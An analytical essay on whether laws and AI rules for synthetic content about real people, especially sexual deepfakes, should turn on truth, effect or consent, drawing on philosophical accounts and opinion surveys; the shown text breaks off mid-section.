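# Should rules for AI content about real people turn on truth or on effect?

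## What does it mean to judge content by truth or by effect?

Laws, platform rules and the instructions that AI companies give their models all restrict some of what people may make or share about other real people. Some of these restrictions apply because the content is false or because someone presents it as real, and others apply because of what the content does to the person in it. The two grounds often lead to the same verdict. A forged video of a politician taking a bribe, for example, both deceives viewers and harms the politician. In other cases the two grounds lead to different verdicts, and cheap image generators have made those cases easy to produce.

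Suppose two nude pictures of the same woman are posted online. One is a photograph she sent to a partner, who posted it after they separated. The other was made by a stranger, who ran a holiday photo of her through an AI app and posted the result with the word "fake" printed across it. Neither picture deceives anybody, because the photograph is genuine and anyone who reads the label knows the AI picture is invented. A rule against deception therefore covers neither picture, while a rule about a picture's effect on the person shown covers both, because strangers are looking at her naked, or at something that passes for her naked, without her consent.

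The labelled fake is a realistic example. DeepNude, an app released in June 2019 that "undressed" photographs of women, left a small "fake" mark on its pictures even in the $50 version, as Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019), in *The State of Deepfakes*, recorded. Williams (2023), in *Exploring Legal Approaches to Regulating Nonconsensual Deepfake Pornography*, observed that most sexual deepfakes carry a label or an advertisement saying what they are, because their makers are mainly after sexual gratification and don't need to fool anyone. (A deepfake is a realistic synthetic image, recording or video of a real person doing or saying what they did not do or say. Synthetic content is the wider class: anything that software has made or altered, text included.)

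### Three kinds of rule

A truth-based rule restricts content because it is false, fabricated or presented as real when it is not. An effect-based rule restricts content, whether real or fabricated, because of how it affects the depicted person, meaning the identifiable real person a picture, recording or text is about. A consent-based rule restricts content because the depicted person did not agree to it, and requires no proof of deception or harm.

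Consent and effect are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse because non-consensual intimate pictures usually do harm. A woman who agreed to the publication of a nude picture and later lost a job over it was harmed, but she has no complaint about consent. A minister who dislikes a dull press photograph may object that he never agreed to it, even though it does him no damage.

Existing law already considers both truth and effect. Defamation is a false statement to other people that damages someone's reputation, so a claim normally requires both falsehood and an effect. Invasion of privacy covers several legal claims, including one for publishing true facts about someone's private life, where truth is not a defense. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual pictures of an identifiable person, genuine or fabricated, that are made or shared without consent, so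 it includes both pictures of the woman.

A single statute can also mix these grounds. The European Union's AI Act has required labels on deepfakes since August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). That requirement is based on truth. On 2 December 2026, a ban took effect on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The ban's wording is based on consent, but its defenders argued from effect. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, co-rapporteur Michael McNamara spoke of apps whose purpose is "humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people. Legislators may well prefer to test for consent even when they are worried about harm, because it is easier to show that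 someone did not consent than that they were harmed.

### Four things that "truth" can mean

The definition of a truth-based rule uses the words "false", "fabricated" and "presented as real", which do not all cover the same content. The labelled nude is fabricated but deceives nobody, so a ban on fabricated nudes would cover it but a ban on deceptive nudes would not, though people would call both rules about truth. At least four separate questions are involved: whether the event happened, how someone made the file, whether the result looks real, and whether the person sharing it presents it as real.

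| Item | Did the event happen? | How was the file made? | Does it look real? | Does the sharer present it as real? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former partner's photograph | Yes | Camera | Yes | Yes |
| AI nude marked "fake" | No | AI app | Yes | No |
| Nancy Pelosi video, 2019 | She gave the speech but did not slur it | Camera footage, slowed down | Yes, to many viewers | Yes |
| Ali Bongo's address, Gabon, 2018 | Yes, so far as forensic analysts could tell | Camera | No, to many viewers | Yes |
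| Old war footage with a new caption | Yes, but elsewhere or earlier | Camera | Yes | Yes, as something else |

The two political videos come from Ajder and colleagues, and they show how badly the four answers can disagree. In the first, someone slowed a recording of Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, until she sounded drunk. Researchers call this a shallowfake or cheapfake, a deceptive clip made with basic editing or moved out of its context. The clip misled many people, but a rule that applies only to AI-made content would miss it because no AI was involved. The second video was a New Year's address by President Bongo of Gabon, which the government released after he had been out of sight for months. His odd appearance led many people to call it a deepfake, and soldiers who attempted a coup a week later cited that appearance as proof that something was wrong with him.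 Later forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation, and the government said he had had a stroke. A rule based on whether a video looks authentic would have wrongly counted this one as fake.

Art and satire provide the opposite case to the Pelosi video. In 2019 the art collective Brandalism released Spectre, a set of deepfakes in which Mark Zuckerberg, Kim Kardashian and others seem to explain how collecting personal data made them rich or powerful. The makers used AI to show events that never happened, but they presented the videos openly as art.

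Official definitions of "deepfake" differ over which of these questions matters. Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator, defines deepfakes as AI-made or AI-altered audio-visual content that misrepresents someone or something, and adds that the intention is usually to deceive. The EU AI Act's definition covers content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The law firm Reed Smith points out that this definition doesn't require any intent to mislead. A picture can therefore be a deepfake under EU law even if its maker is open about having used AI.

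### Three things that "effect" can mean

The most demanding version of an effect-based rule requires evidence that a particular picture hurt a particular person. Such evidence is sometimes plentiful. In 2018 someone circulated a fabricated pornographic video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub in retaliation for her outspokenness. Mahr (2026) writes in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* that few people believed the video was real, but it still set off a flood of sexual abuse and rape threats. However, this kind of evidence exists only after the damage, and the victim usually has to collect it.

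Rule-makers can instead presume harm from the type of content. For example, they may restrict all sexual pictures shared without consent because they conclude that such pictures generally injure people. Williams describes South Korea's 2020 law as requiring no proof that the victim was harmed. Studies link image-based sexual abuse in general to depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts, but Williams noted in 2023 that few had looked at deepfakes separately. The presumption that AI nudes cause harm therefore relied heavily, at that time, on research about genuine ones.

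Making content about someone may also wrong them without causing measurable harm. Suppose a man makes sexual deepfakes of a colleague and keeps them to himself, and she never finds out. Her health, job and reputation are unaffected, but many people will still say that he has wronged her. An effect-based rule can cover this case only if "what it does to the person shown" includes being used in this way. That stretches the word "effect" considerably, and anyone who uses it this way needs to explain what the wrong is.

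Ofcom does not distinguish between these meanings in a footnote acknowledging that deepfakes can do harm without deceiving. Its example is an intimate deepfake of a female political candidate that the audience knows is fake but that could still harm her "reputation, well-being, and sexual autonomy". A court could hear evidence about her reputation and well-being, but injury to her sexual autonomy is much closer to a wrong that is complete as soon as the picture exists.

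Intention is separate from all of these. Virginia's 2019 law applied only where the person sharing a sexual fake meant to coerce, harass or intimidate. Williams objects that a defendant could claim to have acted out of admiration. Even if the claim were honest, the woman in the picture would be no better off.

### How the word arose, and what most deepfakes were

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user called u/deepfakes, who on 2 November 2017 opened a forum of the same name for swapping the faces of female celebrities into pornographic videos. Reddit closed the forum on 7 February 2018, but the software was already spreading by then.

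Public debate nevertheless settled on elections. After the Pelosi video went viral in May 2019, CNBC and Axios ran headlines about the danger to the 2020 campaigns, and Representative Adam Schiff told a House Intelligence Committee hearing that the technology could "disrupt entire campaigns". Mahr finds the same emphasis among early scholars, who treated deepfakes mainly as a problem of authenticity and tried to solve it with detection. This framing led people toward truth-based rules, which are the natural remedy if deception is the problem.

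Critics of that framing usually cite the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic. Ajder and colleagues at Deeptrace, an Amsterdam deepfake-detection company, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in June and July 2019 and classed 96 per cent as pornographic. A 2023 report by Security Hero put the share at 98 per cent of 95,820 videos. FactCheckNI, which checked both figures in February 2026 after politicians in Northern Ireland quoted them, describes Security Hero as a cybersecurity firm, while Mahr describes it as a tech blog.

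The evidence for such precise figures is thin. For the 2019 count, Deeptrace's researchers searched pornography sites directly, including sites that hosted only deepfakes, and found 14,056 videos there. For everything else, they relied mostly on YouTube channels devoted to deepfakes, plus keyword searches on a few smaller video hosts. They would have missed a single political fake posted on an ordinary YouTube account or passed around on WhatsApp. They would also have missed sexual fakes swapped in private chats, so the figures could be too high or too low. FactCheckNI judged the politicians' claims supported by evidence, but it also found that the 2023 report used a similar method, so that report only weakly confirms the earlier one.

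The figures have also become less accurate as later reports repeated them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that 81 per cent of deepfake abuse on YouTube targeted female entertainers. In the original, 81 per cent of the people in the YouTube videos were entertainers, male or female, and 61 per cent of all the people shown were men. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the 96 per cent figure in the present tense, seven years later, while warning that systematic data on prevalence remain limited.

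The share of deepfakes that are sexual depends on whether one counts incidents or videos. IdentifAI, another detection company, analysed 10,000 deepfake "incidents" from 2020 to 2026 and classed 24.6 per cent as political manipulation, Biometric Update reported. The 98 per cent figure counts videos, and a single website can hold an enormous number of them. MrDeepFakes alone hosted about 43,000 in November 2023, depicting some 3,800 people, according to *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024). It seems safe to say that most deepfake videos on the open web have been sexual, but the exact percentage is unreliable and doesn't measure how many people suffered.

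The political and sexual categories also overlap. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 46 women and four men "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. That phrase is loose, since only eight of the 50, all women, had manipulated sexual images of them live online. Others appeared, for instance, on pages that placed a link to an undressing app beside their official portrait.

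### Judging a finished picture and deciding whether to make one

Most of these arguments were developed for content that already exists. A platform's moderator can look at the picture, the caption, the account that posted it and perhaps a complaint from the woman shown, whereas an AI model has to respond to a request before there is any content to judge. Ofcom similarly distinguishes "downstream" services, which enforce rules on what users share, from "upstream" developers, who can prevent creation by filtering prompts or blocking outputs. It warns that filters can also stop legitimate work such as political satire. One company can have both roles. In early 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot Grok digitally undress women in photographs, and hundreds of the resulting images spread across X within days.

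Several of the questions about truth stop being useful when applied to a model. Any picture, voice clip or video it generates is fabricated, so asking how the file was made doesn't distinguish a birthday cartoon from a fake nude. Developers have some control over how realistic the output looks, but whether someone presents it as real depends on what the user does afterwards, including whether they crop out the label. No harm has yet occurred when the content is generated, so judging it by effect means relying on presumptions about that type of content. Usually the only evidence that the depicted person agreed is the user's word.

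Companies set out their answers to such problems in a model specification, a document stating how their models should behave. Lawmakers have also begun to regulate AI systems themselves. The EU's new ban covers systems built to make non-consensual intimate images. It also covers general-purpose systems if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no adequate safeguards. Regulators have to assess the system and its safeguards before they consider any particular image.

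Models also handle genuine material. They write text about real people that may be true, and they edit real photographs that users upload. The former partner could ask a model to sharpen the nude photograph before he posts it, and nothing in the result would be false. The EU ban, as Jarovsky quotes it, exempts alterations that do not expose more of the body or change the nature of a sexual act, so on its face it would not apply either.

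## What is wrong with a fake that deceives nobody?

Two of the cases already described are a good test of philosophers' accounts of why deepfakes are wrong. In one, a stranger posts an AI nude of a woman with "fake" printed across it. In the other, a man keeps a sexual deepfake of a colleague to himself. Neither fake deceives anybody, but the labelled fake has an audience that can make the woman's life worse. The private fake has no audience, so it can't harm the colleague in this way.

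The private fake helps to separate harming from wronging. To harm someone is to make their life go worse, for instance by damaging their health, income or reputation. To wrong someone is to breach a duty owed to them, so that they in particular have a complaint. The two usually go together, but a trespasser who walks through a stranger's house, touches nothing and leaves no trace seems to wrong the owner without harming him. Philosophers call this a bare wronging, and the idea is central to the account of deepfakes in *Deepfakes at face value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026).

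### Deception and trust in recordings

The most familiar complaint about deepfakes is that they make recordings less reliable as evidence. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), the philosopher Don Fallis argued that video will carry less information once anyone can easily fake it, until it proves no more than a drawing does. Viewers will then believe some false recordings and doubt some true ones. Regina Rini, another philosopher, adds that recordings act as a backstop for what people say, because people can use a recording to correct a false account, and the chance that one exists discourages lying. Deepfakes weaken both functions, because a liar can dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

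The argument is roughly that making and spreading deepfakes is wrong, at least without a good excuse, because it is wrong to deceive people or to spoil a source of evidence that everybody relies on, and deepfakes do one or both.

This explains many bad cases, including some without AI. In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Rini and Cohen (2022) describe what happened in 2016 to Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, then governor of Jakarta. Someone cut one word from a recording of his speech, so that he seemed to criticise the Koran rather than his opponents' use of it. He lost the governorship and went to prison for blasphemy.

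The argument does very little for the woman in the labelled fake, because viewers know it is fake. A defender could reply that even honest labels do some damage, since they remind people that software can alter footage undetectably. *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (de Ruiter, 2021) makes this point. But everyone who relies on video shares that complaint, so it gives the woman no grievance of her own. It also applies equally to a malaria charity's film in which David Beckham appears to speak nine languages. Nobody but its maker ever sees the private fake, so it cannot mislead anyone or lower anyone's trust in recordings.

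### The comparison with sexual fantasy

Many people will still think the private fake is wrong. The philosopher Carl Öhman showed how hard it is to say why. In his example, which Kirkpatrick retells, a person puts ordinary pictures of herself online and somebody else uses them to make a pornographic deepfake. Öhman then stipulates that she can never find out and that the deepfake can never reach anyone else. This rules out any worry about leaks, blackmail or her reputation. The result is a set of three claims, each of which looks plausible:

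1. Making a pornographic deepfake of someone without their consent is wrong.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without their consent is normally not wrong.
3. If nobody else can ever see the deepfake or learn of it, there is no morally relevant difference between it and the fantasy.

These claims cannot all be true. A deepfake takes more effort than a fantasy, but this seems a poor reason to reject the third claim, because a deepfake that took one click would seem no better. A deepfake is also a file, unlike a fantasy, but Öhman doubts that this matters by itself once the file cannot spread.

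Öhman resolves this by looking at the practice rather than the single act. Men make most deepfake pornography, other men watch it, and most of the people in it are women. He argues that the practice helps to degrade women, whereas people of both sexes have fantasies. Taken in isolation, the private fake is no worse than a fantasy. It is wrong because of the practice it belongs to, and the labelled fake is wrong for the same reason.

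Kirkpatrick accepts that this explains why deepfake pornography is such a serious social problem, but denies that it identifies the basic wrong. Suppose the person in the private fake is a rich, white, heterosexual man. Kirkpatrick expects most people to say that the maker has wronged him too, and the oppression of women cannot be the reason. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, argues that claims about what pornography does to women as a group may well be sound, but don't explain why the particular woman in the picture has a special objection to it. It is also somewhat implausible that a file nobody can ever learn about contributes to a social practice.

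### Harm without belief

Rini and Cohen focus on the individual woman a deepfake depicts and argue that it can harm her even if no one believes it. They describe three kinds of harm, which depend on deception to different degrees.

Rini and Cohen call one of these harms illocutionary harm, from the philosophers' term for what a person does in speaking, such as promising, confessing or denying. Forcing people to say things they don't want to, as the Chinese Communist Party did when it made members write self-criticisms under Mao, abuses them as speakers. A deepfake that spreads widely can force its target to speak even if it fools hardly anyone. Rini and Cohen illustrate this with a story, which they think is almost certainly untrue, that Lyndon Johnson told an aide to spread a rumour that his opponent had sex with pigs. Nobody would believe the rumour, but the opponent would have to deny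 it.

The content of the fake can even be true. In 2001 a tabloid published genuine photographs of the actress Portia de Rossi with her girlfriend. De Rossi had not come out, and for several years she avoided talking to reporters about it. Rini and Cohen imagine that someone had instead released a deepfake in which she announced that she was a lesbian. Serious newspapers would have treated the announcement as news, and she would have had to confirm or deny it. The fake would have told the public the truth about her sexuality, but it would still have taken away her choice about whether to speak.

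Rini and Cohen call what happens in sexual deepfakes "virtual domination". Users of the original Reddit forum ordered videos of particular actresses in particular sex acts. Rini and Cohen regard this as an extreme form of objectification, in which a real person becomes a toy that does whatever the user wants. A video can objectify someone in this way even if it is labeled as fake.

The remaining harm, which they consider the most speculative, is panoptic gaslighting, where the target is also the audience. Someone plants many slightly altered videos of the target's past until she stops trusting her own memory. In experiments that give the idea some support, people who saw faked footage of themselves cheating in a gambling game were willing to sign false confessions, and many invented reasons why they might have cheated. This harm does depend on deception, so an honest label would largely prevent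 it.

The account works well for the labelled fake. The label saves the woman from having to deny that the picture is real, but she may still have to discuss it with her employer or her family, and strangers are still using her likeness for sex. The private fake is harder because it forces no one to speak. The man may be dominating his colleague in Rini and Cohen's sense, but it is odd to say that an unseen picture has harmed her when it changes nothing in her life. Kirkpatrick makes this objection to harm-based accounts in general. He grants that sexually objectifying a person often wrongs them, but he doesn't think it lowers their welfare when they never meet the person doing it and nobody treats them any differently.

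### Control over one's social identity

Other philosophers argue that the picture violates a right. According to de Ruiter, deepfakes are not wrong in themselves, and whether a given one is wrong depends on whether the person depicted would object to it, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. She gives most weight to the person's objection because, she argues, people's faces and voices are central to their identity, which develops partly through how others see them. A realistic deepfake intervenes in that process without giving the person a say. It also uses the person as a mere means to someone else's ends, which Kant's ethics forbids. She concludes that people should have a moral right against others manipulating realistic digital versions of their face and voice.

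On this account, a label settles only one of the three questions. The stranger who prints "fake" across the nude deceives nobody, but the woman would still object to the picture. Her consent wouldn't settle everything either. In one of de Ruiter's examples, an extremist politician's campaign team secretly orders a fake audio recording in which the politician makes inflammatory statements about a minority. The team hopes to stir up ethnic tension and win votes. The politician has consented, and can easily deny the words because the recording is recognisably fake, but making it is still wrong because of what the team intends.

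Her test also differs slightly from a requirement of consent, because she suggests that a deepfake may be acceptable without permission if its maker has no reason to expect disapproval. A harmless birthday video of a friend could pass. The test is weaker when the person would disapprove but perhaps shouldn't get their way. In May 2018 a Flemish socialist party released a deepfake of Donald Trump urging Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement, and the fake Trump ended by saying that the video was fake. Trump could reasonably have disliked it. If his objection were enough to make it wrong, politicians could veto a whole form of satire. People can't have absolute control over their image, and the test of whether they would object doesn't show where that control should end.

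Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins offer a narrower right. They hold that people have a right that others not tamper with their social identity, because everyone has an interest in shaping their own relationships. Someone who distributes a deliberately non-veridical picture of a person, meaning one that doesn't match what the person is or did, violates this right if she hasn't agreed. The picture doesn't have to make any claim to truth. Story and Jenkins also think deepfakes more worrying than most such depictions because they are so vivid that viewers find them hard to doubt. That helps to explain the labelled fake, since people who know a picture is invented may still find that it colours how they see the woman. (How much labels really change is a question for experiments.)

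Story and Jenkins disagree with Öhman's imagined majority about the private fake. They find it worrying, but say it is not obvious that a person who keeps such a deepfake strictly to himself does anything inherently wrong. This follows from their premises, because a picture that nobody else sees doesn't alter anyone's social identity. It is less clear what de Ruiter's premises imply. She writes that a pornographic deepfake would wrong its target even if only the target saw it, but this still assumes that the target sees it. Kirkpatrick concludes that both accounts explain why spreading these pictures is wrong, but not why making them is.

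Kirkpatrick also has a counterexample about sharing. A pornographic actor has performed a scene, and the film is widely available with the actor's consent. Someone films a body double repeating the scene frame by frame, then swaps in the actor's face. The deepfake shows nothing untrue about the actor and reveals nothing new. Kirkpatrick thinks its maker has still wronged the actor, in a way that accounts based on false depictions or control over information can't explain. Readers who feel little sympathy for the actor's complaint will find this less persuasive than the private fake.

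### Consent to being in pornography

Benn argues from consent directly and leaves harm out of it. Her starting point is ordinary photography. Agreeing to have sex is different from agreeing to a recording of it, which is why a hidden camera in a holiday flat wrongs the guests even though nothing was wrong with what they were doing. From there the argument has four steps:

1. Making a pornographic image of someone requires that person's consent.
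2. An image can be "of" someone in two ways: because the person is identifiable in it, or because it derives from a photograph of them.
3. Both connections can survive alteration by software.
4. Adding sexual material to an ordinary photograph, or putting it among such material, can turn it into pornography.

Making a pornographic deepfake therefore requires the consent of the person whose face or photograph goes into it. Benn supports the third step with the history of retouching. Victorian portrait studios routinely removed freckles and slimmed waists, and phone filters now alter a picture before the user has taken it. If putting a filter on a pornographic photograph doesn't remove the need for consent, there is no obvious point at which further editing would. The fourth step draws on the philosopher Michael Rea's observation that the same nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe could be pornography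 in *Hustler* but not in *Life*. Whether a picture is pornography depends on how its maker can expect most of the audience to use it.

She considers privacy and defamation as alternatives and finds both inadequate. The source photograph may be public and innocent, in which case nobody has intruded on anything private. Defamation requires damage to a reputation, but a false picture of someone as a victim of sexual abuse doesn't show that person doing anything shameful.

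Under this account, both test cases are wrong. The wrong occurs when someone makes the image, so it doesn't matter whether the image is labelled or anybody else sees it. The comparison with fantasy also threatens the account less, because imagining something doesn't produce a pornographic image. Drawings are harder to handle. Benn's second connection, through a photograph, seems to separate deepfakes from sketches, but she also says that purely synthetic pornography can wrong a person if its maker intends the person to be identifiable. By that reasoning, a private pornographic drawing of a recognisable colleague would also need the colleague's consent, which some people will think goes too far.

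Benn also doesn't say how weak the link between a sexual picture and a real person must be before it stops mattering. If someone takes a single pixel from a holiday photo and uses it to set the skin colour in a sexual picture, the link to the person in the photo is probably too weak to matter. This uncertainty affects few cases in practice, because makers of sexual deepfakes nearly always want the person to be recognisable.

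A more serious challenge is to explain why sex should get its own rule. Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, argues that people who accept online sex work cannot consistently judge pornographic deepfakes worse than other deepfakes. On this argument, if selling sexual videos of oneself is a job like any other, then using someone's image sexually is no different from using it in other ways. Supporters of sex work can make the obvious reply that a thing can be fine to sell and still be especially bad to take. Benn assumes something like this when she writes that sex creates a special demand for consent. She points out that a relative may consent to surgery for an unconscious patient but never to sex or pornography. But she suggests that using people's images in advertisements, in news stories about obesity or in invented political speeches may also require their consent.

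### Authority over one's image

Kirkpatrick argues against what he calls the harm-based account, on which deepfakes are wrong when they cause or amount to harm, whether to the depicted person, to society or to people's ability to know things. He argues that the private fake is wrong even under Öhman's stipulations and that it harms nobody, so harm cannot fully explain why deepfakes are wrong.

Kirkpatrick makes the second premise broader than it first sounds. Following the philosopher David Owens, he distinguishes normative from non-normative interests. A non-normative interest is something that is good for a person whether or not anyone has a duty to provide it. Being liked, for example, is good for people, but those who dislike them don't thereby wrong them. A normative interest is an interest in having rights and in being able to decide what others may do. Kirkpatrick claims that the private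 fake sets back none of the colleague's non-normative interests, since her income, friendships, reputation and peace of mind are unchanged.

The positive part explains the wrong through her normative interests. Suppose a man gets a friend to promise not to photograph him, and she secretly does it anyway. He never finds out and the photograph does him no damage, but she has still wronged him. According to Owens, this is because having the authority to permit and forbid certain acts matters to people for its own sake. The same holds for trespass. Kirkpatrick proposes that people have such authority over their own image, and that it includes a specific right against what he calls algorithmic conscription, the use of their face, voice or other biometric features as raw material for synthetic performances. The proposal rests on an interest in authorship, or in being the only source of the actions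 that appear under one's identity.

Kirkpatrick uses a forged cheque to show why a fake can be wrong even if it is accurate or its maker is honest about it. One man owes another £50 and intends to pay. Before he does, the creditor steals his chequebook, forges his signature on a cheque for exactly £50 and cashes it. The amount is correct, but the creditor has made a decision that belonged to the debtor. The forgery would have wronged the debtor even if the creditor had died before reaching the bank. Kirkpatrick thinks deepfakes are similar. The swapped-face film of the pornographic actor is accurate in the same way as the cheque. Labelling a fake is like admitting to a forgery, which doesn't make the forgery permissible. A private fake is like a forged cheque that nobody cashes, and it still wrongs the person it depicts.

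An obvious worry is that this argument would also rule out harmless uses of someone's image. Kirkpatrick lists four that seem fine without permission: showing a hairdresser a photograph of a stranger, painting a celebrity in oils from a public photograph, drawing a crude cartoon of a politician, and looking at a yearbook picture while having a sexual fantasy. On the fantasy, he replies that authority interests govern dealings between people, and a thought is not a use of anyone's image in that sense. A deepfake, however, exists outside its maker's mind. He answers the other cases by distinguishing depiction from simulation. Painters and cartoonists interpret their subject through their own skill, and the result is their act. Deepfake software processes the subject's features and produces a performance that appears to be the subject's own.

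Kirkpatrick's account relies heavily on this distinction, because a drawing, like a deepfake, exists outside its maker's mind. If the man with the private fake had instead painted a lifelike nude of his colleague from her holiday photo, the account would seem to permit the painting, though it holds that the deepfake wrongs her. Yet the two pictures might look the same, and she would presumably mind them equally. The right also depends on biometric features, so it gives her no clear protection against a sexual story that an AI system writes about her using only her name.

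Satire is also a problem for Kirkpatrick's view. His cartoonist doesn't violate the subject's authority, because the cartoon is a crude drawing. But the Flemish video simulated Trump without his permission, so on Kirkpatrick's view its makers violated his authority, however plainly they announced the joke. The same goes for the 2018 BuzzFeed video in which Barack Obama's image mouthed an actor's words as a warning about deepfakes. Kirkpatrick says elsewhere that openly educational deepfakes need not be wrong, but he also makes permission a condition of their use. One way to reconcile these remarks is to treat the violation as one reason against a deepfake, which public benefit can sometimes outweigh. His phrase "morally wrong in part" is compatible with that reading, though he doesn't explain how to weigh the two.

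The first premise of Kirkpatrick's negative argument is also open to doubt. He concedes that some people regard a private fake as fantasy aided by technology, and that the disagreement comes down to intuitions and is at a stalemate. He therefore offers his account to those who already think private fakes are wrong. Someone who agrees with Story and Jenkins about private deepfakes has no reason yet to abandon a harm-based account.

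For anyone who does accept it, the account supports a consent-based rule, because whether a deepfake wrongs someone depends on her permission. Kirkpatrick says that a person can consent to a deepfake that will harm her, and that its maker then doesn't wrong her. Without consent, the harm is a secondary wrong, which may be very serious. The account could support an effect-based rule only if lost authority counted as an effect on the person, and that rule would restrict the same pictures as a consent-based one. Effects would still be useful for deciding how severe a penalty should be, or whether the law should deal with a wrong, since it shouldn't deal with every wrong. Showing that the private fake wrongs the colleague doesn't by itself show that the police should search for it.

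### Which accounts also cover a genuine picture

The former partner who posts a real nude photograph adds a case that most of these accounts were not built for.

| Basis of the objection | Labelled fake, posted | Private fake | Genuine nude, posted without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception and lost trust in recordings | Barely | No | No |
| A practice that degrades women | Yes | Only through the practice | Yes, if the practice includes it |
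| Forced speech and virtual domination | Yes | Domination, but doubtful as a harm | Forced speech |
| Control over realistic digital representation | Yes | Unclear | Not as stated |
| Tampering with social identity | Yes | Probably not | Not as stated |
| Pornography without consent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authority over one's image | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The idea of forced speech extends easily to genuine pictures, such as the tabloid photographs of de Rossi. The right de Ruiter defends, and the one Story and Jenkins defend, do not extend so easily, because the first concerns manipulated representations, the second concerns non-veridical ones, and a real photograph is neither. Story and Jenkins do consider grounding their right in control over what others know about oneself. That interest would count against the former partner, but as a right to privacy, separate from the right they propose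 about false depictions.

Benn's argument needs only one addition, which is that the sexual act, the photograph and its distribution each require separate consent. The woman consented only to the first two. Kirkpatrick likewise says that she authorised one person to see the picture, not everyone on the internet, and he adds that people who look at it take part in the wrong.

His extension can't rest on the right against algorithmic conscription, because no algorithm processed her face to make a genuine photograph. He has to rely on the broader authority over one's image. But he had used the narrower right to answer the charge of giving people too much control, and under the broader one the minister who dislikes a dull press photograph could also claim to have a complaint. Kirkpatrick avoids this by speaking only of intimate pictures here, so he, like Benn, needs a reason why intimate pictures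 are special.

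## Does a label protect the person shown?

A "fake" label can help the woman in a nude picture only if it changes what viewers believe about her, how they treat her, or how she feels about the picture. The most direct test would compare women shown in labelled fakes with women shown in unlabelled ones, but nobody could ethically run it. Researchers have instead asked the public to judge imaginary cases, measured what viewers believe after seeing a labelled fake, and interviewed victims. The opinion surveys are easy to overinterpret, because a stranger's view of a picture doesn't measure how it affected the woman in it.

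### What the public thinks of labelled fakes

In the main study in *Deepfake Privacy* (Kugler and Pace, 2021), a representative sample of US adults rated pornographic deepfakes made without consent as extremely harmful, and an overwhelming majority wanted criminal penalties for the makers. Labelling these videos as fictional did not make them seem any less wrong. However, respondents thought nonsexual deepfakes were substantially less wrongful when they were labelled. They were also more lenient if a nonsexual video didn't show the person doing something inherently defamatory, such as taking illegal drugs.

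People therefore seem to object to the two kinds of fake for different reasons. A fake of a man taking drugs is bad largely because somebody might believe he takes them, and an honest label removes most of that risk. In the sexual case, respondents were objecting to something the label doesn't change. We can't tell from the ratings what it is, and they are compatible with several of the philosophical accounts, including Benn's view that pornography of a person always requires that person's consent.

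Respondents rated the sexual videos as extremely harmful to begin with, and when answers bunch near the end of a scale, they can hide a modest difference between two versions of a question. The result is therefore good evidence that a label doesn't make a sexual deepfake acceptable to most Americans, but weaker evidence that it makes no difference.

### Fabricated and genuine pictures compared

In a follow-up study, Kugler and Pace asked people to compare deepfake pornography with genuine nude pictures shared without consent. Respondents judged making and spreading the deepfake to be as harmful as spreading the genuine picture, and slightly more blameworthy. Kugler and Pace argue from this that US courts should treat bans on both the same way under the First Amendment, rather than treat sexual deepfakes as a kind of defamation.

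A much larger survey came out differently. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, questioned 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023. Respondents rated a list of acts from −2 ("definitely should not be a crime") to 2 ("definitely should be a crime"). They were harsher on genuine material in both of these comparisons:

| Act with genuine material | Act with a deepfake of an ordinary person | Gap in rating | Gap in standard deviations |
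|---|---|---|---|
| Posting or sending it without consent | Sharing it | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Filming or photographing someone without consent | Making it | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The gaps are small to medium, so fabrication mattered to these respondents, but it was far from a full excuse. They also rated their agreement that people "shouldn't get upset" if someone makes a fake video of them without permission. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7, the average answer was between 1.4 and 1.8 in every country.

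The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Kugler and Pace's American study asked about harm and blame, while the ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues asked what should be a crime. Kugler and Pace also compared two acts, making a deepfake and spreading it, with the single act of spreading a genuine picture. Someone who posts a former partner's nude photograph may have received it with her full agreement, whereas a deepfake's maker has acted without consent from the start, which could explain why the deepfake drew slightly more blame. The ten-country survey asked about making and sharing separately, and its largest gap was between making a deepfake and secretly filming someone, which, unlike a face-swap, exposes the person's actual body.

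Neither comparison tests a label directly. Umbach and colleagues described deepfake pornography to respondents as realistic and possibly "hard to recognize as fake", so many respondents probably imagined a picture that could fool people. Only 28 per cent said they knew even a little about the subject beforehand.

Disapproval isn't universal, either. Crest Advisory (2025) surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. Asked whether it was morally and legally acceptable to make, view, share or sell a sexual deepfake of someone who had not consented, about a quarter agreed that it was or felt neutral. The share who approve must be smaller, because that figure includes the neutral responses.

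### Making, sharing and looking

*Violation of my body* (Brigham, Wei and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 315 Americans about cases closely resembling the private fake of a colleague. It asked them to imagine that someone had used AI to make a video of them and that they did not know the video existed. The 18 scenarios varied in what the video showed (a sexual act, playing a sport or saying something), who made it (an intimate partner or a stranger) and why (to harm, to entertain or for sexual pleasure). Each person judged three scenarios, so each scenario had only about 50 judges.

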